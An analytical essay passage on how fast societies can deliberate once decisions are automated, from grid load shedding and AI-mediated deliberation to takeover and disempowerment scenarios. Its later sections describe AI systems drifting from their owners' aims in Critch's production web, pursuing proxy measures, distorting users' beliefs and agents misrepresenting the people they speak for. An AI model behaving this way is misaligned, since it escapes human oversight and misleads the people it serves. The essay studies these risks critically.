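People can spend months or years setting goals, limits and emergency plans, which machines then apply in seconds. Afterwards, people examine the results and change the rules. Sandberg calls such prepared responses "cached" actions and suggests they are most useful when there is some time to act but too little for careful thought.

Load shedding, the automatic disconnection of customers when frequency falls too far, goes through all three stages. Engineers can calculate how many megawatts a grid must be able to cut, but not whose power should go first. A relay typically cuts a whole local line, so sparing a hospital also spares everyone else on its line. Suppose a city has 100 equal lines, must be able to cut 50, and spares 30 that serve hospitals, waterworks or police stations. The 50 must then come from the other 70, so a household on one of those lines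 has a 71% chance of being in the load-shedding scheme, while a household that shares a line with a hospital has no chance.

There are several defensible ways to choose among the 70 lines. Cutting off homes before factories might cost the economy least. Starting with the districts where the fewest people depend on medical equipment would put fewer lives at risk. A rotating order would share the burden. A discount for volunteers would give people a choice, although mostly poorer households might accept it. Choosing among these options is a political decision, even if only the engineer who lists the substations ever thinks about it.

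Britain's scheme was triggered on 9 August 2019, after a lightning strike and the loss of an offshore wind farm, part of a gas power station and many small generators. About 75 seconds after the strike, frequency fell to 48.8 hertz, and relays cut off roughly a million customers. Frequency returned to normal within five minutes, and everyone had power again within about 45.

The review stage then exposed a weakness in the scheme. Ofgem, the energy regulator, reported in January 2020 that the relays had disconnected about 890 megawatts of demand, but the grid operator saw a reduction of only about 350 megawatts. The difference probably arose because the relays also cut off small generators in the same districts. The scheme dated from a time when little generation was connected to local lines.

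Deliberating in advance can be very slow. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how the United States revised its rule for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and advocates argued over how to treat older people, urgent cases and different demographic groups. They produced an algorithm that weighs ten variables, and both doctors and patient groups praised it. By their account, the process took 20 years, although the main change took effect in 2014, about a decade after the review began. The old rule remained in use in the meantime, but the delay harmed patients who would have fared better under the new one.

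### When the rules no longer fit

A rule made in advance covers only the situations that the people who wrote it foresaw. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) call the situations outside the rule a "rule blind zone", where a system has to rely on people's flexible judgement. That works if people have time to use their judgement, but they did not have time when a problem arose that Spain's load shedding was not designed for.

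Rules can also fail in situations that somebody foresaw. During a winter storm in February 2021, the Texas grid operator ordered utilities to cut up to 20,000 megawatts of power. People gave the order, but the utilities used lists prepared beforehand to choose which lines to shut off. Few owners of gas wells and pipelines had applied for protected status, so the utilities cut power to some of the equipment that supplied fuel to power stations. Federal investigators had raised the question of protecting such equipment after a cold spell in 2011. Texas officially counted 246 deaths from the 2021 storm. After the storm, its legislature required officials to identify critical gas facilities.

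Some limits become outdated because nobody updates them. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, a threshold that dates from the early 1970s. It had not changed by 2025, when adjusting it for inflation would have raised it to more than $75,000. The rule now covers people paying cash for a used car, and banks filed about 20.8 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year.

People can deliberate over a rule for a long time and still overlook its inputs. Many US hospitals used to estimate kidney function with a formula that adjusted for race and made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were. Those patients therefore started gaining waiting time later, which lowered their priority for a transplant. The national transplant network banned the formula in 2022 and then told hospitals to restore the lost time. According to the Associated Press, more than 14,000 Black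 patients had received credit by early 2024. People had argued for years about how much waiting time should count, but they seem to have given much less attention to the formula that determined when it began.

Regular review limits the damage. Suppose rules go out of date at a rate $\rho$ per year and officials check and correct each one every $T$ years. The average share of rules that are out of date is

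$$1-\frac{1-e^{-\rho T}}{\rho T}$$

If rules go out of date at a rate $\rho$ of 5% a year, checking them every ten years leaves 21% out of date on average. Checking every two years cuts this to 5% but takes five times as many reviews. An expiry date would force officials to look at a rule again, but they could renew it without much thought. A load-shedding scheme that expired by accident would also leave the grid unprotected.

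### The Habermas Machine

AI might help people reach such decisions sooner. The best-known experiment is in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). The researchers, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, named their system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher. It mediates by collecting each person's views privately and then proposing a statement the group might accept.

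Groups of about five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member had five minutes to write an opinion, and the opinions averaged 65 words. One language model drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system chose a winner by simulating an election with those predicted rankings. The members then ranked the best drafts themselves and criticised the winner, and the system used their criticisms to write new versions. Each question took about 15 minutes, and the members never spoke to each other.

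The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK. In 75 of the groups, one member acted as mediator and wrote a rival statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The human mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they were not professionals and did not receive a round of criticism to work with. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the system would compare with an experienced mediator.

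The researchers also measured agreement as the percentage on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other. A group split three to two scores 20, and a group split four to one scores 60. The average rose by about eight points after deliberation, as if one person had joined the majority in every fifth group. Participants reported no change in their own view in 60% of rounds. Agreement did not rise in other groups that only read and rated each other's opinions, so exposure to different views was not enough. But views converged by a similar amount in the rounds where a human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from mediation in general rather than from AI.

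The system's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 29%. After the criticisms, that weight rose to 36%.

A further 200 people, chosen to match the UK population, met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in 2023. The share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change. These sessions had no expert testimony or fact-finding, which a real citizens' assembly normally includes. The system does not check facts either, so a group of misinformed people could agree on a misinformed statement.

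Some critics object to the goal of consensus itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory, in which people reason together freely without having to agree. Tessler and colleagues (2026) reply in part that a statement can also record a group's disagreements. That would help, but the researchers trained the system to win approval, and a vague statement can be easier to approve than a precise account of a dispute.

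Independent evidence is mixed. Gelauff and colleagues found in 2023 that people rated online discussions with Stanford's automated moderator about as highly as those with human moderators. But *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey of 1,850 Germans in which some groups were much less willing to accept AI in deliberation. If those people avoided an assembly, it would be less representative, however good its statements were. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) adds that earlier comparisons with human facilitators mostly judged single messages or tightly controlled exchanges. They provide less evidence about how AI affects a free discussion that has to end in a decision.

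### Which steps become faster

AI is most useful for reading, summarising and drafting. The UK government reported in May 2025 that its Consult tool had sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures into nearly the same themes as officials had. It estimated that the tool could save 75,000 days of staff time a year across 500 consultations. The same year, nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, proposed ideas for the area's future and voted on each other's, and software from Google's Jigsaw unit summarised the results. Participants did not discuss the proposals, so the exercise was closer to a detailed opinion poll than to deliberation.

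The remaining steps limit the total gain. Sandberg mentions Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much faster a task becomes when only part of it speeds up. If that part takes a share $a$ of the original time and becomes $s$ times faster, the whole task becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-a)+a/s}$$

Suppose a consultation takes 20 weeks and officials spend eight of them reading and summarising. If AI did that work instantly, the consultation would still take 12 weeks, making it only 1.67 times as fast. *Habermolt* (2026) similarly points out that AI mediators can combine thousands of opinions, but that people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

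Trust also takes time. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people who never meet have little chance to develop trust or empathy, and that a policy may be hard to carry out without that trust and empathy. Changes of mind may be just as hard to speed up. In a trial reported in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023), an AI assistant suggested messages to people discussing a divisive political question. Their partners rated the conversations more highly, and both sides became more willing to let opponents express their views, but policy positions did not measurably change. The other changes are still a benefit, since people who disagree have to go on living together.

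Larger groups also create more to check. One person could read 1,000 opinions of 65 words each (65,000 words) in under five hours, so Tessler and colleagues overstate the difficulty when they write that a human could not combine even 20 opinions, let alone 1,000. But few participants would read that much to find out whether the machine had invented or omitted something.

Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would write a statement for each table, combine those statements in groups of ten, and then combine the ten results. Residents could easily check the statement from their own table, but the views of small minorities could be lost in the process. Suppose each statement includes a view only if at least two of its ten sources contain it. If residents are seated at random, a view held by 100 of them will almost certainly reach the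 final statement, but a view held by 30 has about a 7% chance.

People could save much more time by letting AI agents deliberate for them. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) tests a process in which an agent interviews a person and then represents her in a discussion with other agents, which play members of the public, governments and companies. Agents can exchange arguments in seconds, but they may misrepresent the people they speak for. If a good argument changes an agent's position, the person it represents has not heard the argument and may not agree. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, prefer systems that help people take part without replacing their judgement. They warn that even these systems may flatter users, reproduce biases from their training data or encourage people to rely on them too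 much.

### Machines that check machines

When there are too many decisions for people to examine, a second machine can check them all. Take the earlier example of 104 reviewers facing a million decisions a day, of which 100 are grave errors. Suppose a checking program catches 90 of those errors and wrongly flags 1% of the sound decisions. It would pass about 10,100 cases to the reviewers, roughly as many as they can review. But more than 99% of these would be false alarms, which makes it harder for reviewers to stay alert.

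Such estimates are too optimistic if the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the system it checks. Suppose a share $c$ of errors have a cause that every checker overlooks, and each of $n$ checkers independently misses a share $q$ of the rest. The share that gets past all of them is

$$c+(1-c)\,q^n$$

If $c$ is 30% and $q$ is 10%, one checker misses 37% of the errors, two miss 30.7%, and even a hundred would miss 30%.

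Systems developed separately can still make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities independently write 27 versions of the same program. Across a million tests, several versions failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Elliot Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern among AI models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

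A checker is more useful if it uses different evidence from the system it checks, as ground radar did in the Soviet false alarm of 1983. A second program that repeated Robodebt's income averaging would have confirmed every unlawful debt.

Someone also has to decide which cases go to a person. Liu and Xu propose letting AI decide low-risk matters alone, requiring human supervision for moderate risks, and leaving high-risk decisions to people. This is sensible where people have time, but some decisions are too numerous or too fast for human review. Liu and Xu class content moderation as a moderate risk, yet large platforms make millions of such decisions a day. Load shedding affects hospitals and homes, but it happens too quickly for anyone to approve.

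Another approach is to send a case to a person when the expected loss from a mistake exceeds the cost of review:

$$pL > c_r$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the machine is wrong, $L$ is the loss if it is, and $c_r$ is the cost of the review. Whether a review is worthwhile can depend on whose loss counts. Suppose a welfare system has a 2% chance of wrongly refusing a claim, the family would lose 2,000 units, and a review costs 20. The expected loss to the family is 40, so a review is worthwhile. But a wrongful refusal costs the agency nothing directly, and may save it money. If the agency counts only its own losses, it will never treat a refusal as an exception.

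The agency that pays for reviews should therefore not set the threshold alone. A legislature could set it publicly, and affected people could have a right to request a review even when the machine has not flagged their case as unusual. Reviewing a random sample of the remaining cases would show what the threshold misses.

### Danaher's objection

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the legal philosopher John Danaher argues that a government could use all these methods, decide accurately, and still lose its claim to be obeyed. ("Algocracy" means rule by algorithms.) He holds that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand how they are made. Algorithms that are too complex or secret for people to follow make both harder, even when they produce good results. Danaher considers whether to resist such systems and give up their benefits, or to adapt to them,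 for example by making people better at understanding them. He doubts that either would fully solve the problem.

Sandberg sees a related danger. Governments can most easily speed up routine, well-defined work, such as processing standard applications. Because this work becomes cheap and fast, they may come to favour it over slower work that requires social understanding, and end up governing in a more limited way.

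One reply to Danaher is that societies already hand decisions to experts whose reasoning most citizens cannot follow. Few voters could check a central bank's economic models or a drug regulator's statistics. Danaher adapts his argument from the philosopher David Estlund's objection to rule by experts, which holds that knowing better does not by itself give anyone the right to rule. If that objection ruled out all delegation, it would rule out central banks too. The comparison therefore depends on what makes delegation to experts acceptable.

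*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that delegation does not disempower people as long as they keep effective decision rights, ways to replace whoever or whatever decides, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The Bank of England does fairly well by this standard. The government sets its inflation target, a committee votes on interest rates eight times a year and publishes its reasons, and Parliament can question the members or change the law. A load-shedding relay can also meet the standard, because its rule is simple enough for a regulator to explain and officials can change the settings.

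The school district in Houston, Texas, used scores from a private company's software to judge its teachers, and the company kept its method secret. In 2017, a federal judge allowed the teachers' lawsuit to proceed because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. The district could not check them either, so it had delegated a decision it could not supervise. It later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

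Machines can be easier to examine than experts in one respect, because an investigator with access to a program can change a single fact about an applicant, such as her sex, and run it again to see whether the result changes. Nobody can repeat an official's decision like that, and officials may not know their own reasons. But people in an agency can object to an unlawful rule, as government lawyers did before Robodebt began, or refuse to carry it out, while a program will keep applying it.

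The comparison is weakest when the system changes quickly. Parliament can supervise the Bank of England partly because the Bank's powers and purpose stay much the same for years. A company may replace an AI model every few months, so the model officials tested may no longer be the one making decisions. To keep the kind of control they have over an agency, officials would have to test each major update before it took effect, or limit updates to the number they could test properly.

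## What if the whole of society speeds up but people do not?

Officials can keep up with changing AI models by limiting updates to the number they can test. Keeping up would be harder if weapons, medicines, media and the economy all began to change several times faster at once. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into ten years, and that people would struggle to make decisions fast enough.

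### A century in a decade

In one thought experiment, everything that happened from 1925 to 2025 is compressed into the ten years after 1925. People would have walked on the moon in mid-1929. The Second World War would have lasted about seven months, and the Cuban missile crisis, which took 13 days, would have lasted 31 hours. President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum.

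If people had also thought, talked and travelled ten times faster, a tenfold speed-up in technology would not have mattered, because the same events would simply have happened sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse are concerned with asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up but human thought and institutions do not. This is equivalent to a century in which technology changed at its actual speed but everyone was awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day, which would have left people a tenth of the time to understand the same inventions.

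Fixed schedules make this worse. At ten times the speed, 40 years' worth of technological change would happen between one US presidential election and the next. Agencies could handle some of the extra work by hiring more people, such as ten times as many examiners to review ten times as many drug applications. But a country can't divide the questions in an election among more voters, because the same electorate has to consider all of them.

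The argument combines the claim that technology will speed up with the claim that decisions will suffer if it does. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other.

### Will technology speed up?

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that each year companies can run about 25 times as many AI systems of a given ability, because the cost of running each system falls tenfold and companies have 2.5 times as much computing power. This makes little difference to total research effort while people do most of the research. But if AI systems ever did as much research as people, and both trends continued, total research effort would grow 13-fold in the following year.

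Progress would grow by much less than research effort, because easy discoveries run out and researchers working in parallel duplicate work. Allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that making a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow at least 600-fold over that decade. In their conservative scenario, research effort grows ten-million-fold.

The main weakness in this calculation is that experiments take time. If a drug trial takes three years, only three can be run in a row in a decade, however many researchers there are. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for these delays by raising the required growth in research effort to 10,000-fold, but this is a guess. They also argue that average progress could still be very fast if mathematics, computing and simulation advanced quickly enough to make up for slower fields.

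AI could also speed up its own development. In a simple model, $R$ is the total research done so far on AI software, and the quality of the software is $R^r$. If AI does all the research on a fixed set of computers, at a rate proportional to its quality, then in suitable units

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = R^r$$

If $r$ is 1, total research doubles at regular intervals. If $r$ is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, until something outside the model limits it. If $r$ is 0.5, each doubling takes 41% longer, so AI helps but the acceleration dies out. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance that this kind of feedback would make progress accelerate.

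They wrote in March 2025 that the length of the tasks AI models can complete was doubling about every seven months, and the trend has since become steeper. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days, although later estimates by others are closer to four months. These figures come from well-defined tasks with clear results, unlike much research.

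### Would decisions get worse?

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that in a faster decade, people would face choices that are hard to reverse, such as how to control new weapons or who may own resources in space, without time for long debate or for learning from mistakes. They do not claim that such a decade would be worse overall than a century at the usual pace. It could bring cures and wealth much sooner.

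Institutions can sometimes speed up a great deal. British regulators authorised a Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, less than 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, although vaccines had typically taken about ten years. Companies overlapped testing stages that they would normally have run one after another, and regulators reviewed the data as it arrived. But governments spent heavily and set other work aside to deal with the emergency, which they could not do for every new technology.

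AI advice could also speed up decisions. But by Amdahl's law, making a decision ten times faster would require AI to take over the work that fills nine tenths of the time, and to do it almost instantly. AI might be able to read evidence that quickly, but it probably could not speed up bargaining between governments as much.

MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore recommend making some decisions early. Governments could agree on ways to share power before any of them has a decisive lead, start designing laws on the rights of digital beings, and build AI tools for negotiation and advice. These preparations would have some value even if progress were slower. But people might commit to rules for technologies they do not yet understand, and those rules might soon be out of date.

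### The production web

People could also lose control without anyone choosing to give it up. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Andrew Critch, 2021) describes how competition between companies might lead to this.

His story begins with software that recommends business decisions. Managers find that it can run their staff directly, and companies that do not use it fall behind. The most automated companies negotiate and deliver faster, so they increasingly trade with each other. Together they can mine materials, generate electricity, build factories and write software, and they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Human-run banks are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they need to audit the companies.

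Meanwhile, customers get plentiful, cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that anyone was harmed. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely keeping them satisfied. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they are too dependent on the companies for basic needs to shut them down. The companies eventually use up or destroy resources that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

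Critch tells the story again with engineers automating their work before managers do. In a third version, banks automate and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow richer, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. All three versions end the same way. He calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", one that reaches much the same result whichever people or machines carry out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up.

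In the story, competition keeps production speeding up, much as feedback loops keep a power grid stable. One cautious company would not change the result, because others would take its customers. Critch therefore wants to reduce competitive pressure and find ways for companies to cooperate, as well as make each AI system safer.

The early steps are more believable than the last ones. If each company's AI faithfully served its owners, it could warn them of the danger and help them negotiate an agreement with other companies. The owners would have a strong reason to accept, because they need drinking water too.

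Critch answers this objection with the example of a board of directors that meets regularly with its automated chief executive. The meetings keep the company close to what the directors want, but they also slow it down. Once rivals stop holding such meetings, the directors tell the AI to go ahead without consulting them. It obeys, and the company gradually moves away from what they want. This is another prisoner's dilemma, because each board gives up deliberation to keep pace with its rivals, although every board would prefer that all companies keep the meetings.

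Whether this makes the directors lose control depends partly on how long the disadvantage lasts. If keeping people in charge costs a company a tenth of its value once, it can stay at 90% of its rival's size indefinitely. But if keeping them in charge holds its growth to 20% a year while its rival grows by 30%, it will be half the rival's size after about nine years and a tenth after 29. Having people approve every deal would slow growth every year in this way. Having them decide once a year what to do with the profits would slow it far less, so owners might be able to give up daily decisions and still keep control of the company's purpose.

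### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from companies to states and culture. They observe that these systems serve human interests reasonably well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems need human work and thought. A government that mistreats its people may lose workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did their jobs, the government would have less reason to look after them.

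The process does not require AI to deceive anyone. *Gradual disempowerment*, a summary of the problem by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how it might happen. A financial firm earns more by letting AI trade, or a politician wins an election with AI advice, and their rivals copy them. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI, and the share price collapses because the AI had the better business strategy. Officials find that they do not understand a public service well enough to change it. People notice only then that the AI systems have been pursuing measures of success that differ from what is good for humans.

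Speed matters most when organisations remove people from decisions. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions come to see human deliberation as inefficient because algorithms are faster, so they cut it. In its account, people then get less practice at making such decisions, and eventually nobody can challenge the machines. The study of Polish colonoscopy centres is weak evidence for the loss of skill, but nobody has observed the whole sequence.

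David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, summed up the political part of the argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He thinks Western states have protected freedom and property for the past two or three centuries largely because doing so made them richer and stronger. Citizens without work might also constantly press the government for larger payments, which would give it a reason to weaken their influence.

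Countries that live on oil money offer a partial test of whether citizens keep power when the state needs their work less, since their governments depend less on taxpayers. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross found that countries more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make governments more authoritarian. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it stayed one. This suggests that citizens may keep power they no longer earn through work if their institutions are already strong. However, Norway still needs workers, soldiers and civil servants, which a fully automated state would not.

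Kulveit and colleagues argue that if people lost influence in one area, they would find it harder to keep it in the others. Companies made rich by automation could spend their money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, which would make it harder for people to protect their jobs through the state. Organising through the media could also become harder, because AI could by then produce much of what people read.

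AI may already influence how some individuals think. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that it could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but with millions of conversations a day, that would still affect many people. The paper also warns that people working with AI might outcompete people working alone, even if the AI led them to express values they did not really hold.

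According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, delegation becomes permanent disempowerment only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. A company that could return to human managers within a year, at some cost, would not meet this condition. But a law that lets parliament dismiss an automated agency would not be a realistic means of regaining influence if nobody outside the agency knew how to pay pensions.

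### Objections to gradual disempowerment

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways in which one loss of influence leads to another, but in his view they neglect feedback in the other direction. People who lose their jobs or political influence would probably strike, protest, vote for new parties or refuse to use the technology. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could by itself cause a major social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives, much as a false rumour can start a run on a healthy bank.

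Jedlička is right that a smooth decline without serious conflict is unlikely, but the prospect of conflict makes the future harder to predict, not clearly safer. Resistance, like other forms of control, acts after a delay. If people begin to organise only after companies and governments have stopped depending on them, a strike will no longer put pressure on anyone. Conflict could also give a government another reason to automate its police.

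Another reply is that good AI advisers would solve the problem. If everyone had an AI that understood their interests, it could tell them how to vote, what to avoid and when a policy would eventually take away their influence. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope, but gives two reasons it might not be enough. People can see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as when countries drift towards a war that none of them wants. And a government might not let citizens use an AI that would help them organise effectively against it.

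Even good advisers might not prevent a few people from gaining most of the power. If AI faithfully obeys its owners, those who own the most of it could stay in control while everybody else loses influence. This could happen even if humanity as a whole never loses control to machines.

80,000 Hours adds that some people would not consider the outcome a catastrophe, since people might live happily if benevolent machines ran society well. The organisation is very uncertain how likely any of these scenarios is. This uncertainty seems reasonable, because the argument depends on how several large systems would interact in conditions that have never existed.

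### Societies divided by speed

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagined a world in which some minds run much faster than others. An "em" is a computer emulation of a particular person's brain, which thinks and feels as that person would. Its owner can run it faster by paying for more computing power, and Hanson expects a typical em to think about 1,000 times as fast as a human. While a person slept for eight hours, such an em would live through 11 months.

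Hanson predicts that ems would form separate classes according to speed, because it is hard to work or talk with someone who thinks much faster or slower. Fast ems would have higher status, and managers would often run faster than the workers they supervise. Ems running at 1,000 times human speed would also have to be within 15 kilometres of each other to get a reply in what felt like a tenth of a second, even if their messages travelled at the speed of light.

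In Hanson's account, the economy of ems (computer emulations of human brains) doubles about every month, and the whole era may last only a year or two. Humans have time for one or two elections in that period, but a typical em experiences one or two thousand years. Ordinary humans no longer work. Those who own property or shares live comfortably as the economy grows, and those who own nothing depend on charity. Hanson thinks ems would probably respect human property because the same laws would protect their own.

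That protection seems fragile, because over those thousand years, ems could redesign their laws many times between one session of a human parliament and the next. But since ems would have human minds, they could deliberate among themselves, and their society would move too fast only for the slow people outside it.

Hanson's scenario depends on brain emulation arriving before other AI of similar ability, which now looks unlikely. In 2024 scientists published a complete map of the connections in an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a map of its connections would not by itself be a working emulation. Today's fast AI systems are not copies of people, so nobody can assume they would keep human values while slower people caught up.

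### The long reflection

Some philosophers propose giving people much more time to decide at least the largest questions. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord argues that humanity should first reduce the risk of its own destruction to a very low level and then spend a long time considering what kind of future it wants. He calls this period the long reflection. People would continue ordinary life and could make technological progress, but they would postpone choices that might permanently determine humanity's future. MacAskill defends a similar idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022).

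The case for waiting rests on option value. A civilisation that settled other star systems under mistaken values might never be able to correct the mistake, while even a very long delay could do little harm by comparison. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth delaying space settlement by more than ten million years. This is because ten million years is less than 1% of the lifetime of a civilisation that can last for billions of years.

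Hanson attacked the proposal in a 2021 essay, *'Long Reflection' Is Crazy Bad Idea*. He argued that somebody would have to stop every country, company and group of settlers from acting before the reflection ended. This would probably require a world government, which might suppress unwelcome views or refuse to give up its power. In that case, the long reflection would have locked in humanity's future, which its supporters hoped to prevent.

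Reflection might also fail to produce agreement. People who reason carefully can still start from different values, and they might learn less from a period of reflection without competition or practical experiments than from trying out different ways of life. Supporters can reply that people do not need to agree completely, and could use the time just to rule out the worst futures and find arrangements that let different groups live as they choose. MacAskill himself considers a full long reflection unlikely, and treats it as an ideal to approach by keeping options open and encouraging many cultures to experiment.

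The proposal also depends on reaching safety first. If new weapons keep appearing, waiting prolongs the danger. If technology advances a century in a decade, people may have to make permanent choices before any reflection could begin. The waiting periods of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed for AI development are a much smaller measure, which might allow time to test a model but not to decide what humanity should aim for.

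### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that society will speed up so much. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products, and adopting those products. New methods may appear every month, but people must learn to use the products, and organisations have to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, as it did with electricity. Factories gained little from replacing a central steam engine with an electric motor until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around many small motors.

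They note that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, partly because regulators require evidence of safety. They also think companies that give up control too early often lose out to competitors. Cruise lost its permits after one of its driverless taxis dragged a woman in San Francisco, and it later closed its taxi business, while its more careful rival Waymo expanded.

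This is a strong answer to the first half of the production web story, in which companies gain by handing decisions to machines. It is weaker where the harm falls on outsiders or appears years later. Courts and regulators slow adoption only as long as governments want them to, and a government afraid of falling behind a rival may relax its rules.

Some dangers do not depend on wide adoption. A new weapon can change the balance of power when a single army has it, even if most businesses still use ten-year-old software. An AI company can also use a new model for its own research immediately, before hospitals or banks adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about the economy as a whole while MacAskill and Moorhouse are right about research.

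### Evidence from 2026

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Even if that work had previously taken 26% of the total time and Claude had done it instantly, the whole process would have become only 1.35 times as fast.

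AI agents did less well in an independent test. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave them questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the original projects rejected both results. Two cases are too few to measure how often agents succeed, but they suggest that doing the work and judging whether it is good are different skills.

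The combined effect on progress is still hard to see. Epoch AI, which tracks the technology, combines many test results into a single index of ability. The best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to its September 2026 data insight. If AI were already greatly speeding up its own development, the index should be rising faster each year, but there is little sign of that so far. However, the jump that Anthropic reported happened within the past year, and its effects may appear only in later models.

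In one paper, more than 20 researchers take the possibility of faster progress seriously. Some of the paper's tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (September 2026). Those extrapolations assume that recent trends continue, which is the point in dispute.

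Businesses are changing much more slowly. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, the share would take more than four and a half years to reach 50%, and a firm can count as a user without changing much. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%.

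Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Writing code became much faster, but people still had to decide what was worth releasing and whether they wanted to use it. An AI laboratory that writes code for its own experiments doesn't need customers to adopt it, so the lack of a matching rise in downloads is weak evidence of how fast its research will go.
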